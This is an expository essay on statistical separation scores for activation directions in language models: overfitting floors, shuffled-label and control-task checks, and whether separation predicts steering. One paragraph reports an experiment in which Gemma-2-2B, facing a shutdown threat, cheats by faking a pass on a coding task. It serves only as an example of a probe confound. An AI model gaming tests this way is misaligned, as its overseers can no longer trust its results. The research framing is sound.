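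Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, uses a closely related score to track how seven concepts become separable across the layers of 35 models. His separation is the length of the difference in means divided by the square root of the average of the two traces. The square of this separation is twice Bhattarai and Alhanai's SNR, so an SNR of 0.01 corresponds to a separation of 0.14. When the noise is equal in all dimensions, the separation equals d/√p.

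The conversion to d depends heavily on the assumption of equal noise. Without it, the relation is

SNR = (d²/2) × (share of the within-class variance that lies along the difference in means)

where d weights the two classes equally and the share uses their average covariance. With equal noise the share is 1/p. In real models it can be far larger or smaller. Henry warns that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate the trace in residual streams, and that two layers with equal separation can therefore differ in how well the best possible classifier would do.

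With 4,096 dimensions of variance 1, a difference in means of length 9.05 gives d = 9.05 and an SNR of 0.01. Raising the variance of four dimensions to 10,000 each increases the average trace from 4,096 to 44,092 and lowers the SNR to 0.0009. If the classes don't differ along those four dimensions, d is still 9.05 and the separation is almost perfect, but the equal-noise formula would give d = 2.8. If the whole difference lies along one of the four, the SNR is still 0.0009, but d is only 0.09 and no linear classifier could do appreciably better than guessing.

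Henry chose the trace of Σ as the denominator knowing that it ignores the shape of the noise. The squared Mahalanobis distance accounts for that shape but requires inverting Σ, whereas the trace is easy to calculate and needs no fitting. Comparing layers by this score is reasonable as long as the shape of the noise stays roughly constant from layer to layer. If a rogue dimension grows between two layers, the score falls whether or not the concept has become harder to detect.

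In contrastive pairs, variation that both members of a pair share, such as the topic of the question, cancels out of Bhattarai and Alhanai's difference in means. It remains in Σ⁺ and Σ⁻, however, and lowers the SNR. A dataset with varied questions could therefore have a lower SNR than a repetitive one, even if both gave equally precise vectors.

### An SNR for directions learned from a few examples

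Total variance matters as a denominator when a researcher has to estimate the direction from a small sample, even if most of that variance has no effect on the projections. With a small sample, noise in every dimension tilts the estimate away from the true difference in means.

In *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) calculated how much this hurts performance in few-shot learning, which is learning a category from a handful of examples. Their learner averages the activations of m training examples of each of two concepts and assigns a new example to the concept with the closer average. This is the same as projecting the new example onto the difference in means and placing the threshold at the midpoint.

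For new examples of concept a, tested against concept b, the predicted error rate is Φ(−SNR_a), with

SNR_a = ½ × [S + (T_b/T_a − 1)/m] / √(1/(D_a m) + O_b/m + O_a)

T_a and T_b are the total variances of the two concepts. The other quantities are:

- S, the signal, is the squared distance between the true class averages divided by T_a. When the two concepts have equal total variance, S is twice Bhattarai and Alhanai's SNR and the square of Henry's separation.
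- D_a, the dimensionality, measures over how many dimensions concept a's variance is spread. It is T_a² divided by the sum of the squared variances along the concept's principal axes. It equals p if all p axes have the same variance and 1 if there is variance along only one axis.
- O_a and O_b, the signal-noise overlaps, measure how much each concept varies along the line between the class averages. O_a is the variance of concept a along that line, multiplied by the squared distance between the averages and divided by T_a². O_b does the same for concept b, also divided by T_a².

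The term (T_b/T_a − 1)/m is a bias that arises when one concept varies more than the other. The average of a few widely scattered examples tends to be far from the true centre, so new examples of the more variable concept often lie closer to the other concept's average. With one training image each of two flowers, prairie gentian and plumbago, the learner correctly classified 87% of new prairie gentian pictures but only 44% of new plumbago pictures, which is worse than guessing.

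High dimensionality helps by making distances more predictable. The learner compares distances from the new example to the training averages, and these distances vary by chance with the particular examples drawn. If the variation is spread over many dimensions, the chance deviations largely average out. This benefit holds for a fixed signal S. Extra dimensions that contain only noise also raise T_a and lower S, so they can do net harm. Dabholkar and Barak (2024) use this effect in *When predict can also explain* to compare models of brain activity. Models with unnecessary internal structure do worse when a readout learns from few examples, and in their analysis of a learner like Sorscher and colleagues', the disadvantage fades gradually as examples are added.

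As m grows, every term divided by m approaches zero, leaving only S and O_a. The formula then reduces to half the distance between the class averages, divided by concept a's standard deviation along the line between them. For two classes with equal spread, this is d/2, and the accuracy is Φ(d/2), the midpoint accuracy from the conversion table. Cohen's d along the true difference in means therefore describes the learner's performance with unlimited examples, while the few-shot SNR describes its performance with m examples. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a broader family of tasks: the error due to low dimensionality shrinks with more training examples, but the error due to noise along the coding directions doesn't.

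Two distributions with the same d can need very different numbers of examples. For 4,096 dimensions with equal noise and d = 9.05, the calculation needs one more term, which measures how far the two concepts vary along the same axes and is also divided by m. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2025) includes this term in its version of the formula. With the term included, the SNR is 0.98 for five examples per class, which gives an accuracy of about 84%, and 3.2 for 100 examples, which gives 99.9%.

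The four rogue dimensions, with variances of 10,000, reduce the dimensionality from 4,096 to about 5. If the classes don't differ along them, d is still 9.05, but a direction estimated from five examples per class performs no better than guessing, and reaching 98% accuracy would take more than two million examples per class. The low total-variance SNR is a useful warning of this problem, although it badly understates d. The theory assumes that the examples of the two classes are drawn independently. With contrastive pairs, rogue variation that both texts share cancels out of the estimate, so far fewer examples may be enough.

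### Tests of the few-shot formula

Sorscher and colleagues tested the formula on an image-recognition network trained on 1,000 categories, using 1,000 new ones. The learner classified further images from two new categories with an average accuracy of 98.6% when given five images of each, and 92.0% when given one. The predicted errors closely matched the measured ones across the pairs of categories, and also for recordings from macaque visual cortex.

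Other groups have found similar results. St-Yves and colleagues found that the SNR predicted five-example error very accurately in brain scans of people looking at photographs. In *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025) applied the formula to four networks that solve visual pattern puzzles, and it predicted the networks' errors on rules they had not seen in training. All this evidence comes from vision, so we don't yet know how accurate the formula is for concepts in language models.

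A total-variance score can miss large improvements in how easily categories can be learned. In Sorscher and colleagues' image networks, few-shot error fell fairly steadily from the early layers to the late ones, but the signal S barely changed in the early layers and rose sharply only in the last few. The early improvement came from higher dimensionality and smaller signal-noise overlap, so a plot of total-variance SNR by layer would have shown almost no progress in those layers.

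In a second experiment, Sorscher and colleagues estimated the average activation for each category from its name alone, by mapping word vectors into the image network's activation space. These estimates were typically further from the true averages than a single image's activation was. But the images varied less along the lines between these estimates, which more than made up for the weaker signal. Accuracy was 93.4%, compared with 92.0% for directions learned from one image of each category.

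Accounting for the noise can improve a direction further, as it does for the Fisher discriminant, but only with enough data. Sorscher and colleagues compared their learner with a max-margin classifier, which takes the scatter of the training examples into account. The two performed about equally well with up to roughly eight examples per concept, and the max-margin classifier performed better with more.

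### What a report of SNR needs to include

Researchers who report a score have to state whether it is squared and whether its denominator adds or averages the variances of the two classes. Henry's score and Bhattarai and Alhanai's differ only in these choices and contain the same information. Researchers also have to state whether the noise is variation along one direction or in all dimensions. If it covers all dimensions, readers can convert the score to d using the number of dimensions and the share of variance along the direction.

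Researchers also need to describe the examples they used to calculate the noise. For background text, they should name the corpus and give the average and spread of its projections onto the direction. For pairs, they should give either the correlation between partners or the ordinary d alongside the paired d. The number of examples and how the researchers found the direction also matter, partly because total-variance SNR is above zero in a finite sample even when the classes don't differ.

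Most of these problems disappear if a paper reports the underlying quantities as well as the ratio. A reader can calculate all four scores in the table from the mean and standard deviation of the projections for each class and for background text, the standard deviation of the paired differences, the length of the difference in means, and the two traces. For a detector of something rare, a paper should also report the false-positive rate on ordinary text at the chosen threshold and the expected frequency of the concept, because no ratio of gap to spread includes either.

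## How few examples and many dimensions inflate the measured separation

A direction computed from a small sample separates that sample even when the two classes don't differ. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests*, drew two sets of 50 points from the same 1,000-dimensional normal distribution and trained a linear classifier to tell them apart. The two sets formed well-separated clusters along the classifier's direction. When Wei and colleagues shuffled the labels and retrained the classifier, the new groups separated about as well.

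A language model's activations have several thousand dimensions, and researchers often have only a few hundred examples, so any score computed on the same activations that produced the direction can overstate the separation. Some steering studies compute their scores this way.

### The score when there is no difference

The derivations of the no-signal score below are original, but they start from the distribution of the difference in means given by Wei and colleagues.

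Suppose each class has n independent examples from the same normal distribution, with variance σ² in each of p dimensions. Each class average has variance σ²/n in every dimension, so the difference between the averages has variance 2σ²/n. Its squared length adds up p such terms:

‖difference in means‖² ≈ 2pσ²/n

When the examples are projected onto this difference, the gap between the classes equals its length. In normal data, the scatter of examples around their class average is independent of the average itself, so the within-class spread along the direction is still about σ. Dividing gives

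d on the training data ≈ √(2p/n)

With p = 4,096, this separation is about 9 for n = 100 and 5.2 for n = 300. Both values correspond to an AUROC above 0.999, even though the labels are unrelated to the activations.

The separation arises because the direction is computed from the same examples it is measured on. With n = 100 and σ = 1, an example's dot product with itself is about 4,096. The example makes up a hundredth of its class average, so including it changes its own dot product with the difference in means by about 41. Dividing by the difference's length of 9 gives a shift of about 4.5 along the direction, upward for every example in one class and downward for every example in the other. New examples weren't used to compute the direction, so they get no such shift and the expected held-out d is zero.

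The total-variance SNR, which divides the squared gap by the sum of the two classes' total variances, has a floor too:

SNR ≈ (2pσ²/n) / (2pσ²) = 1/n

Randomly assigning examples to two classes of 100 produces an SNR of 0.01 on average, which converts to a d of about 9 when 4,096 dimensions are equally noisy. Subtracting 1/n from a measured SNR, where n is the number of examples per class, removes this bias on average.

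A real difference may barely show up in the training score. If the true difference in means has a d of D, the equal-noise calculation gives

training d ≈ √(D² + 2p/n)

held-out d ≈ D² / √(D² + 2p/n)

For D = 3 and n = 100, the training score is 9.5, barely above the 9.05 expected with no difference. The held-out score is 0.94, well below 3, because most of the estimated direction is noise. This score correctly measures how well that direction separates new examples.

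### Effective dimensions

Activations don't vary equally in every dimension, and this lowers the floor for d. If Σ is the within-class covariance, the difference in means has covariance 2Σ/n and an expected squared length of 2 Tr Σ/n. It tends to point along the dimensions with the most variance, where the within-class spread is also largest. The variance of the projections is therefore about Tr(Σ²)/Tr Σ, which gives

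d² ≈ (2/n) × (Tr Σ)² / Tr(Σ²)

The fraction (Tr Σ)²/Tr(Σ²) is the participation ratio, which Wakhloo and colleagues use as the effective number of dimensions that neural activity spans. It is also the dimensionality D_a in the few-shot formula.

The table gives the no-signal floors for unpaired examples. The 50 effective dimensions are illustrative and were not measured in a particular model.

| Examples per class | d, 4,096 effective dimensions | d, 50 effective dimensions | Total-variance SNR |
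|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18.1 | 2.0 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 300 | 5.2 | 0.6 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

The bottom row helps explain a finding that seems to contradict the top rows. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026) reports that classifying by the nearest class average performs near chance on shuffled labels, and that computing the averages on separate data makes a negligible difference in large samples. The formula gives the same result if n is large compared with the participation ratio.

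The floor for total-variance SNR is 1/n whatever the shape of the noise. In the earlier example with four rogue dimensions, the participation ratio is about 5, so with 100 examples per class the floor for d drops from 9 to about 0.3 while the floor for SNR stays at 0.01. Rescaling every dimension to the same variance, a common step before training a probe, would in this example raise the participation ratio back to 4,096 and the floor for d back to 9.

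Estimating the participation ratio from the same small sample gives a value that is too low. With 100 examples per class and 4,096 equally noisy dimensions, the sample covariance gives a participation ratio of about 190, which would predict a floor of 1.9 instead of 9. Subtracting 1/(2n − 2) from the reciprocal of the estimate corrects most of the bias, but the difference is small and uncertain. Shuffling the labels is usually a better way to find the floor.

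### Pairing the examples

Contrastive pairs lower the floor because whatever the two texts share cancels out of the difference in means. If partners' activations have a correlation of ρ in every dimension, the variance of the difference in means falls from 2σ²/n to 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. The within-class spread doesn't change, so

d on the training data ≈ √(2p(1 − ρ)/n)

Noise alone produces a smaller measured separation when the two texts in each pair have correlated activations. With 100 pairs and 4,096 equally noisy dimensions, this floor is 9 for unrelated texts, 2.9 when the correlation ρ is 0.9, and 1.3 when ρ is 0.98. The floor for total-variance SNR also falls, to (1 − ρ)/n, where n is the number of pairs.

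Matching the texts more closely doesn't lower the floor of paired d, because its denominator, the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, shrinks by the same factor as the gap. The floor stays at √(p/n), which is 6.4 in this example. A large paired d on training data is therefore weak evidence, even when the pairs are very well matched.

### Trained probes

A trained probe overfits more easily than the difference in means, because training can adjust the probe's direction to fit individual examples, while the difference in means uses the labels only to compute two averages.

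Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how many ways of labelling a set of points a linear boundary can separate. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets out the proof, which adds one point at a time. If a boundary that separates the existing points can pass through the new one, a tiny shift puts the new point on either side, so that labelling produces two separable labellings instead of one. Making the boundary pass through a given point uses up one dimension. For m points in p dimensions and a boundary through the origin, the count C(m, p) therefore satisfies

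C(m + 1, p) = C(m, p) + C(m, p − 1)

A linear boundary can separate every labelling of m examples in p dimensions when m is no larger than p, and exactly half of the labellings when m = 2p. The points must be in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points on one line through the origin. With 200 examples and 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can therefore fit any set of random labels perfectly.

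A low participation ratio doesn't prevent this inflation. Rescaling a dimension doesn't change whether a separating boundary exists, so an unpenalised probe can use dimensions with almost no variance as easily as the dominant ones.

Cohen's d can even be infinite when there are at least as many dimensions as examples. Some directions then project all the examples of one class onto a single point and all the examples of the other onto a different point, leaving no spread within either class. Statisticians call this data piling. *The maximal data piling direction for discrimination* (Ahn and Marron, 2010) shows that there are infinitely many such directions and studies the one that puts the two points furthest apart.

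The gap along this direction is nearly as large as the gap along the difference in means. With 100 random examples per class in 4,096 equally noisy dimensions of variance 1, the two gaps are about 8.8 and 9.05, and the within-class spread along this direction is zero instead of 1. On new examples, the spread returns to 1 and the expected gap is zero.

Data piling also affects the Fisher discriminant. Sadeghi and Becker note that when the covariance matrix has no inverse, reducing their regularisation towards zero produces the direction of maximal data piling instead of the Fisher discriminant. This direction is the part of the difference in means that lies outside all the within-class variation in the sample.

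How strongly a probe overfits depends on its penalty. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (Carmichael and Marron, 2017) analyses the support vector machine, a linear classifier designed to separate classes by the widest margin. With a strong enough penalty and equal class sizes, its direction is exactly the difference in means. With a weak penalty and more dimensions than examples, its direction behaves like a version of the maximal data piling direction. Sadeghi and Becker point out that if the classes are separable, a logistic-regression probe also approaches the widest-margin direction as its penalty goes to zero.

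Extra dimensions can also worsen performance on new data. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish correct from incorrect answers, using only the few combinations of dimensions most closely related to the labels. For the smallest GPT-2 model, AUROC peaked at 0.76 with three dimensions and fell to 0.62 with 32.

### Hedges' correction

There is a standard small-sample correction for Cohen's d, but it addresses a different problem. In 1981 the statistician Larry Hedges showed that d overestimates the true effect on average, because dividing by a standard deviation estimated from a few examples inflates the ratio. The usual remedy is to multiply d by

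1 − 3/(4(n₁ + n₀ − 2) − 1)

For the worked example with five projections per class, the correction factor is 0.90 and d falls from 1.90 to 1.71. With 100 examples per class, the factor is 0.996, so a no-signal training score of 9.05 becomes 9.02. The correction assumes that the researcher chose the direction without looking at the examples. It does not remove the inflation caused by fitting the direction to them, so it is suited to a small held-out sample.

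### Topics, templates and sources

Testing on held-out examples removes the inflation from fitting individual texts, but a random split leaves the same templates, topics and sources in both halves. If one class contains more examples from certain topics, a direction that tracks those topics will also separate the classes well in the held-out half.

The floor formula extends to this case. Suppose each class covers G topics, no topic appears in both, and a share r of the within-class variance consists of differences between topics. With many examples per topic, and topic differences shaped like the rest of the variation, the expected d on a random held-out split is about

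√(2r × participation ratio / G)

even if the concept itself makes no difference. For 50 effective dimensions, ten topics per class and r = 0.3, this is 1.7, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.89. Collecting more examples of the same topics doesn't lower it. Only more topics, or putting every topic in both classes, will help.

*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes what seems to be an example of this. In the experiment, Gemma-2-2B faced a coding task it had already failed seven times, a threat of shutdown, and a way to fake a pass. The 17 conditions combined different versions of the task with different steering settings. The experiment then tested whether logistic-regression probes could predict from the last token of the prompt whether the model would cheat.

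AUROC was 0.80 to 0.90 in ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four-fifths of the examples and tests on the rest in rotation. It was 0.71 to 0.82 when the test examples came from a batch of samples left out of training, and between 0.49 and 0.52 at every layer tested when they came from conditions left out of training. Cheating rates ranged from 0% to 56% across conditions, so a probe could predict cheating fairly well by recognising the condition.

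For example, if the model cheats 50% of the time in half of the conditions and 10% of the time in the others, recognising which half a prompt belongs to is enough for an AUROC of 0.74, without any information about the individual response.

The post describes the 0.80 to 0.90 as a score within conditions, but its explanation only works if the folds mixed conditions, since recognising a condition can't help to rank responses from that same condition. LessWrong also automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written with language models. The post is weak evidence by itself, but *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found the same pattern in classifiers that detect malicious prompts. Ordinary cross-validation overestimated their performance on unseen datasets by 8 to 16 percentage points across four language models. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the raw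 activations with 89% accuracy, and the directions that identified the dataset partly overlapped with those relevant to safety.

### Control tasks

Another way to expose this kind of shortcut is to give the probe a meaningless task that allows the same shortcut. Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed this method in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* for probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, a 2018 language model. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary had a randomly assigned part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these assignments, so a probe can only succeed by recognising words and memorising their labels.

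Control tasks detect memorisation that a random held-out split misses. In a control task, each word keeps the same random label throughout, and most words in the held-out text also appeared in training, so memorising the labels improves performance on both. If labels were instead drawn afresh for every token, performance on held-out text would be at chance.

Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. These are their results on ELMo's first layer, with accuracies in percent and selectivity in percentage points.

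| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one is nearly as accurate on the control task, which requires memorising meaningless labels. Even the linear probe gets 71% on it. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). The first layer's small advantage in accuracy may come from making individual words easier to recognise.

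*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a control is an odd benchmark. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in the control task it always has one label, so the ideal solution is to memorise each word's label. The objection is a good reason not to use selectivity to measure how much grammar a layer contains, but it matters less when the aim is to find out how much of a score a known shortcut could produce.

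The control has to preserve the shortcut in the dataset. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into another run would work. Copying works more often for states from early in the chain, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gave all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but removes any other relationship between states and labels. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat the second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

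### Checking a reported separation

The basic check is to compute d on held-out examples after making every choice, including rescaling and the choice of layer, on the training examples. Otherwise, the best of 30 noisy layers will look better than it is. Cho and colleagues chose the layer and the number of dimensions inside each training fold and found little bias from these choices. AUROC changed by 0.005 in Qwen2-7B and 0.026 in GPT-2-Large. Chance would have a larger effect with smaller test sets.

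The next step is to shuffle the labels, find the direction again and recompute the score, perhaps 100 times or more. This gives the floor without assuming anything about the shape of the noise. With contrastive pairs, the shuffle should swap labels at random within each pair, because shuffling across pairs ignores the correlation within pairs, which lowers the floor.

Cohen's d isn't the best score for a shuffling test on training data. Wei and colleagues compared two sets of 50 points that had the same average in 1,000 dimensions but came from distributions with different spreads. The gap between the projected averages was about the same with real and shuffled labels, but the t-statistic, which like d divides the gap by the spread, was much larger with the real labels. Points from the wider distribution lie further from the centre and pull the direction more strongly towards themselves.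 Shuffling mixes them with points from the narrower distribution in each class, which widens the spread of the projections within each class and makes the shuffled scores too low. Testing the gap alone avoids this problem for normally distributed data with equal class sizes.

Random directions can't replace shuffled labels as a control, because they aren't fitted to the examples and so can't show how much fitting inflates a score. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that random directions had an AUROC near 0.5 at every layer of six models, and takes this as confirmation that its trained direction found something real. But random directions average 0.5 for any two classes, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1. Individual random directions also stay close to 0.5. If two classes have a d of 9 in 4,096 equally noisy dimensions, their d along a typical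 random direction is 9/√4,096 = 0.14, which gives an AUROC of 0.54.

The third check is to split the data by group, so that all the texts from one topic, template or source are in either the training set or the test set. Cho and colleagues grouped their examples by question, because the same question appears with both correct and incorrect answers. The right grouping depends on what the detector will have to handle. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) left out whole collections of essays when testing probes for language proficiency, because exam questions link an essay's topic to the candidate's level. Such a split doesn't stop the probe from learning topics during training, as the paper notes, but it lowers the test score of a probe that relies on them.

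A new dataset collected by different people for a different purpose is a harder test. With questions grouped, Cho and colleagues' probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 across 11 models on one dataset. Probes trained on a single dataset then scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on others, so some ranked correct answers below incorrect ones more often than not. Training on several datasets together raised the range to 0.73 to 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. This is good evidence that the datasets share a signal, though the models may not use it.

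The scores should also be comparable between datasets, not just well ordered within each. *Latent Undertow* (2026) left out each of 29 datasets in turn and tested several kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A small neural network had an average AUROC of 0.844 on the left-out datasets that contained both classes, but only 0.747 when the paper pooled all their scores, so a threshold that suited one dataset would have been wrong for another.

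The held-out score needs a confidence interval. For n independent test examples per class and a direction fixed beforehand, the standard error of d is about √(2/n + d²/(4n)). With 50 examples per class and d = 2, the standard error is about 0.24, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 2.5.

The interval will be too narrow if many of the examples are variants of one another, because 200 statements that reword 20 facts may carry little more information than 20 statements would. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) accounts for this by resampling medical facts instead of individual statements. It resamples the facts with replacement 1,000 times, keeps the correct and incorrect versions of each fact together, and recalculates AUROC each time. This method still treats the direction as fixed. To include the uncertainty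 from finding the direction, a researcher also has to resample the training facts and refit the probe each time.

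## The case that well-separated activations mark a direction that will steer

Some steering researchers argue that if a separation score passes these checks, it also predicts whether steering along the direction will change the model's behaviour. They start from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models store many concepts as directions, so that moving an activation further along a concept's direction expresses more of that concept.

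If a model stores a behaviour along one line, examples with and without the behaviour should form two compact clusters on that line, so finding such clusters suggests that the researcher has found the line. Adding the difference in means shifts every example by the distance between the cluster centres, which should move most examples without the behaviour to the other cluster. Braun argues that if the clusters overlap or spread widely, any single shift will be wrong for many examples.

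If the projections are normally distributed with equal spread, the share of examples without the behaviour that end up past the midpoint equals the midpoint accuracy, Φ(d′/2). This share rises from 69% at d′ = 1 to 98% at d′ = 4.

A direction that separates activations well will steer the model only if later layers also respond differently to activations on the two sides of the midpoint. The evidence that such directions steer therefore comes from comparing separation scores with steering results.

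### Thirty-six datasets in one model

Braun and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B-chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's personality and attitudes. In one set, the model chooses between $10 now and $100 in a week, and taking the $10 counts as the behaviour. For each set, they computed the difference in means at layer 13 from 250 pairs, then added it while the model answered 500 new questions.

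The outcome was the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities, and the logit difference is the score of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the score of the other answer. Braun's thesis compares d′ with three measures based on it:

- the average change in the logit difference when the vector is added at full length
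- the share of questions on which the logit difference falls, so that steering moves the answer the wrong way
- the dataset's rank by steerability, where steerability is the slope of the average logit difference against steering strength, from −1.5 to 1.5 times the vector

Datasets with a higher d′ did better on all three, and the rank correlations were statistically significant. Along the difference in means, the two classes barely overlapped in the most steerable datasets and overlapped heavily in the least steerable.

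Steering was still unreliable. The answer moved the wrong way on about a third of all questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. The separation argument doesn't predict this by itself, because the push raises every projection by the same amount. A low d′ can explain why some examples fall short of the midpoint, but not why some answers move the wrong way.

Braun explains the backward moves with a second measure, directional agreement, which is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the activation difference within each pair. If these differences point in many directions, their average may fit any one question poorly, and for some questions it may point against the needed change. Directional agreement correlated with d′ and, like d′, with all three measures of steering.

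The evidence is weaker for other ways of finding the direction. The classes didn't overlap along the Fisher discriminant, even in an example from the least steerable datasets. But Braun fitted that direction to 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, where a linear boundary can separate two classes however the activations are labelled, so we can learn little from the lack of overlap. Across the 36 datasets, d′ along the Fisher discriminant wasn't significantly correlated with d′ along the difference in means.

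### Six models and 38 datasets

A result from one layer of one model could be a coincidence, so Bhattarai and Alhanai compared their total-variance SNR with steerability at every layer of six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They used 26 datasets about personality and attitudes, five about truthfulness and seven about safety, all in a two-choice format. They computed the vector and the SNR from half of each dataset and measured steerability on the other half, again as a slope of the logit difference.

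Within individual models, the Pearson correlation between SNR and steerability ranged from 0.69 (Llama-3.1-8B) to 0.82 (Gemma 3 12B). Rank correlations were a little lower, at 0.62 to 0.79. Directional agreement predicted steerability about as well as SNR. Its rank correlation was slightly higher in all six models, although the paper's text describes SNR as the best predictor by both types of correlation. Two measures of the shape of the activation clouds, both more elaborate, predicted steerability less well.

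These correlations pool every combination of dataset and layer, so they could arise just because the middle layers both separate and steer well. To test this, Bhattarai and Alhanai subtracted each layer's average from both quantities and correlated what was left, which shows whether datasets with higher SNR steer better at a given layer. The correlation across all models was 0.74. They also subtracted each dataset's average instead, to test whether layers with higher SNR steer better for a given dataset. The correlation was again 0.74, but the rank correlation fell to 0.56, so some of the linear relationship probably comes from a few layers with extreme values.

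The correlations are less precise than they look. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.74 for Llama-3.1-8B, from a bootstrap that resamples the data points as if they were independent. There are 1,216 points, one for each combination of 32 layers and 38 datasets, but neighbouring layers have similar activations, and all the points for a dataset share the same questions. If only the 38 datasets counted as independent, the interval would be about 0.48 to 0.83. That is still well above zero, so the relationship is real for this kind of data, but small differences between models or measures mean little.

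### The length of the push

SNR might predict steerability partly because both depend on the length of the difference-in-means vector. Bhattarai and Alhanai added each vector at its natural length and measured steerability as the change in the logit difference per multiple of that vector. A vector twice as long therefore changes the activations twice as much per unit of strength. Its squared length is also the numerator of SNR, so some correlation is built in.

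Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the two parts of SNR separately on the personality datasets. The table gives the Pearson correlation of each with steerability.

| Model | Squared gap alone | Total variance alone | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.64 | −0.24 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.67 | −0.23 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | −0.12 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | −0.17 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.03 | −0.19 | 0.70 |
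| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.12 | −0.25 | 0.65 |

In the Qwen and Gemma models, the squared gap accounts for much of SNR's ability to predict steerability, and in Qwen 3 4B it predicts steerability better than SNR does. In the Llama models, it has almost no linear relationship with steerability, although its rank correlations are 0.49 and 0.44. Dividing by the variance matters in those models, so the vector's absolute length can't fully explain why SNR predicts steerability.

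The relative length of the push could still matter. The square root of twice the SNR is the length of the push divided by the typical within-class spread over all dimensions. A dataset with a high SNR therefore gets a push that is large compared with the within-class variation, which might change the output more even if its direction were no better. The 36 datasets in Llama-2-7B-chat raise the same problem. In the least steerable ones, the differences within pairs partly cancel, and a typical difference is more than four times as long as the resulting vector, compared with only about twice as long in the most steerable ones.

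Rescaling all the vectors to the same length relative to the within-class spread would distinguish between these explanations. If SNR still predicted steerability, the quality of the direction would matter as well as the size of the push. Bhattarai and Alhanai don't report this test.

### Recovering a known direction

To find out what SNR detects, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations in which they knew the true direction. Each activation was the sum of one target feature and a random selection of 20 to 120 background features, all unit vectors. The target feature was slightly stronger on average in one class than in the other. They computed the difference in means from 400 pairs and measured its cosine similarity with the target, across 6,000 runs with different dimensions, numbers of features and gaps between the classes.

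SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with recovery of the target direction. Its correlation with the number of active background features was −0.33, and with the greatest similarity between any two features it was −0.01. Bhattarai and Alhanai conclude that SNR predicts steerability because it tracks how closely the difference in means matches the true direction of the behaviour. How sparse or entangled the features are seems to matter less.

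A correlation this high is close to what the arithmetic requires. With n independent examples per class, sampling noise adds about 1/n to the measured SNR. It follows that

(cosine similarity with the true difference in means)² ≈ 1 − 1/(n × SNR)

For n = 400, an SNR of 0.005 implies a cosine similarity of about 0.71, and an SNR of 0.025 implies 0.95. At a fixed sample size, SNR therefore measures how much of the estimated vector is sampling noise. In the artificial data, the true difference in means is also the target direction, because nothing else differs on average between the classes.

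Sampling noise probably doesn't explain why some real behaviours are hard to steer. Braun found that, for most of his datasets, vectors from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs. The 150 pairs were part of the 500, which raises the similarity. Even after correcting for this overlap, a vector from 250 pairs would have a similarity of about 0.95 with the vector from unlimited pairs. Braun and colleagues therefore had good estimates of the difference in means for most of their datasets, yet steerability varied greatly.

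The main uncertainty is whether the true difference in means is the direction the model uses to choose its answer. The artificial data can't settle this because it has no later layers and nothing to steer.

### Choosing a layer by d-prime

Steering usually involves trying many layers and strengths and checking the output each time. A separation score could shorten the search, because researchers can compute it from the activations they already used to build the vectors. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tested this on five behaviours in three models with eight or nine billion parameters. A full search over 22 layers and five strengths took 110 steered runs per behaviour. Searching only the layer with the highest d′ took five runs, and searching the three layers with the highest d′ took 15.

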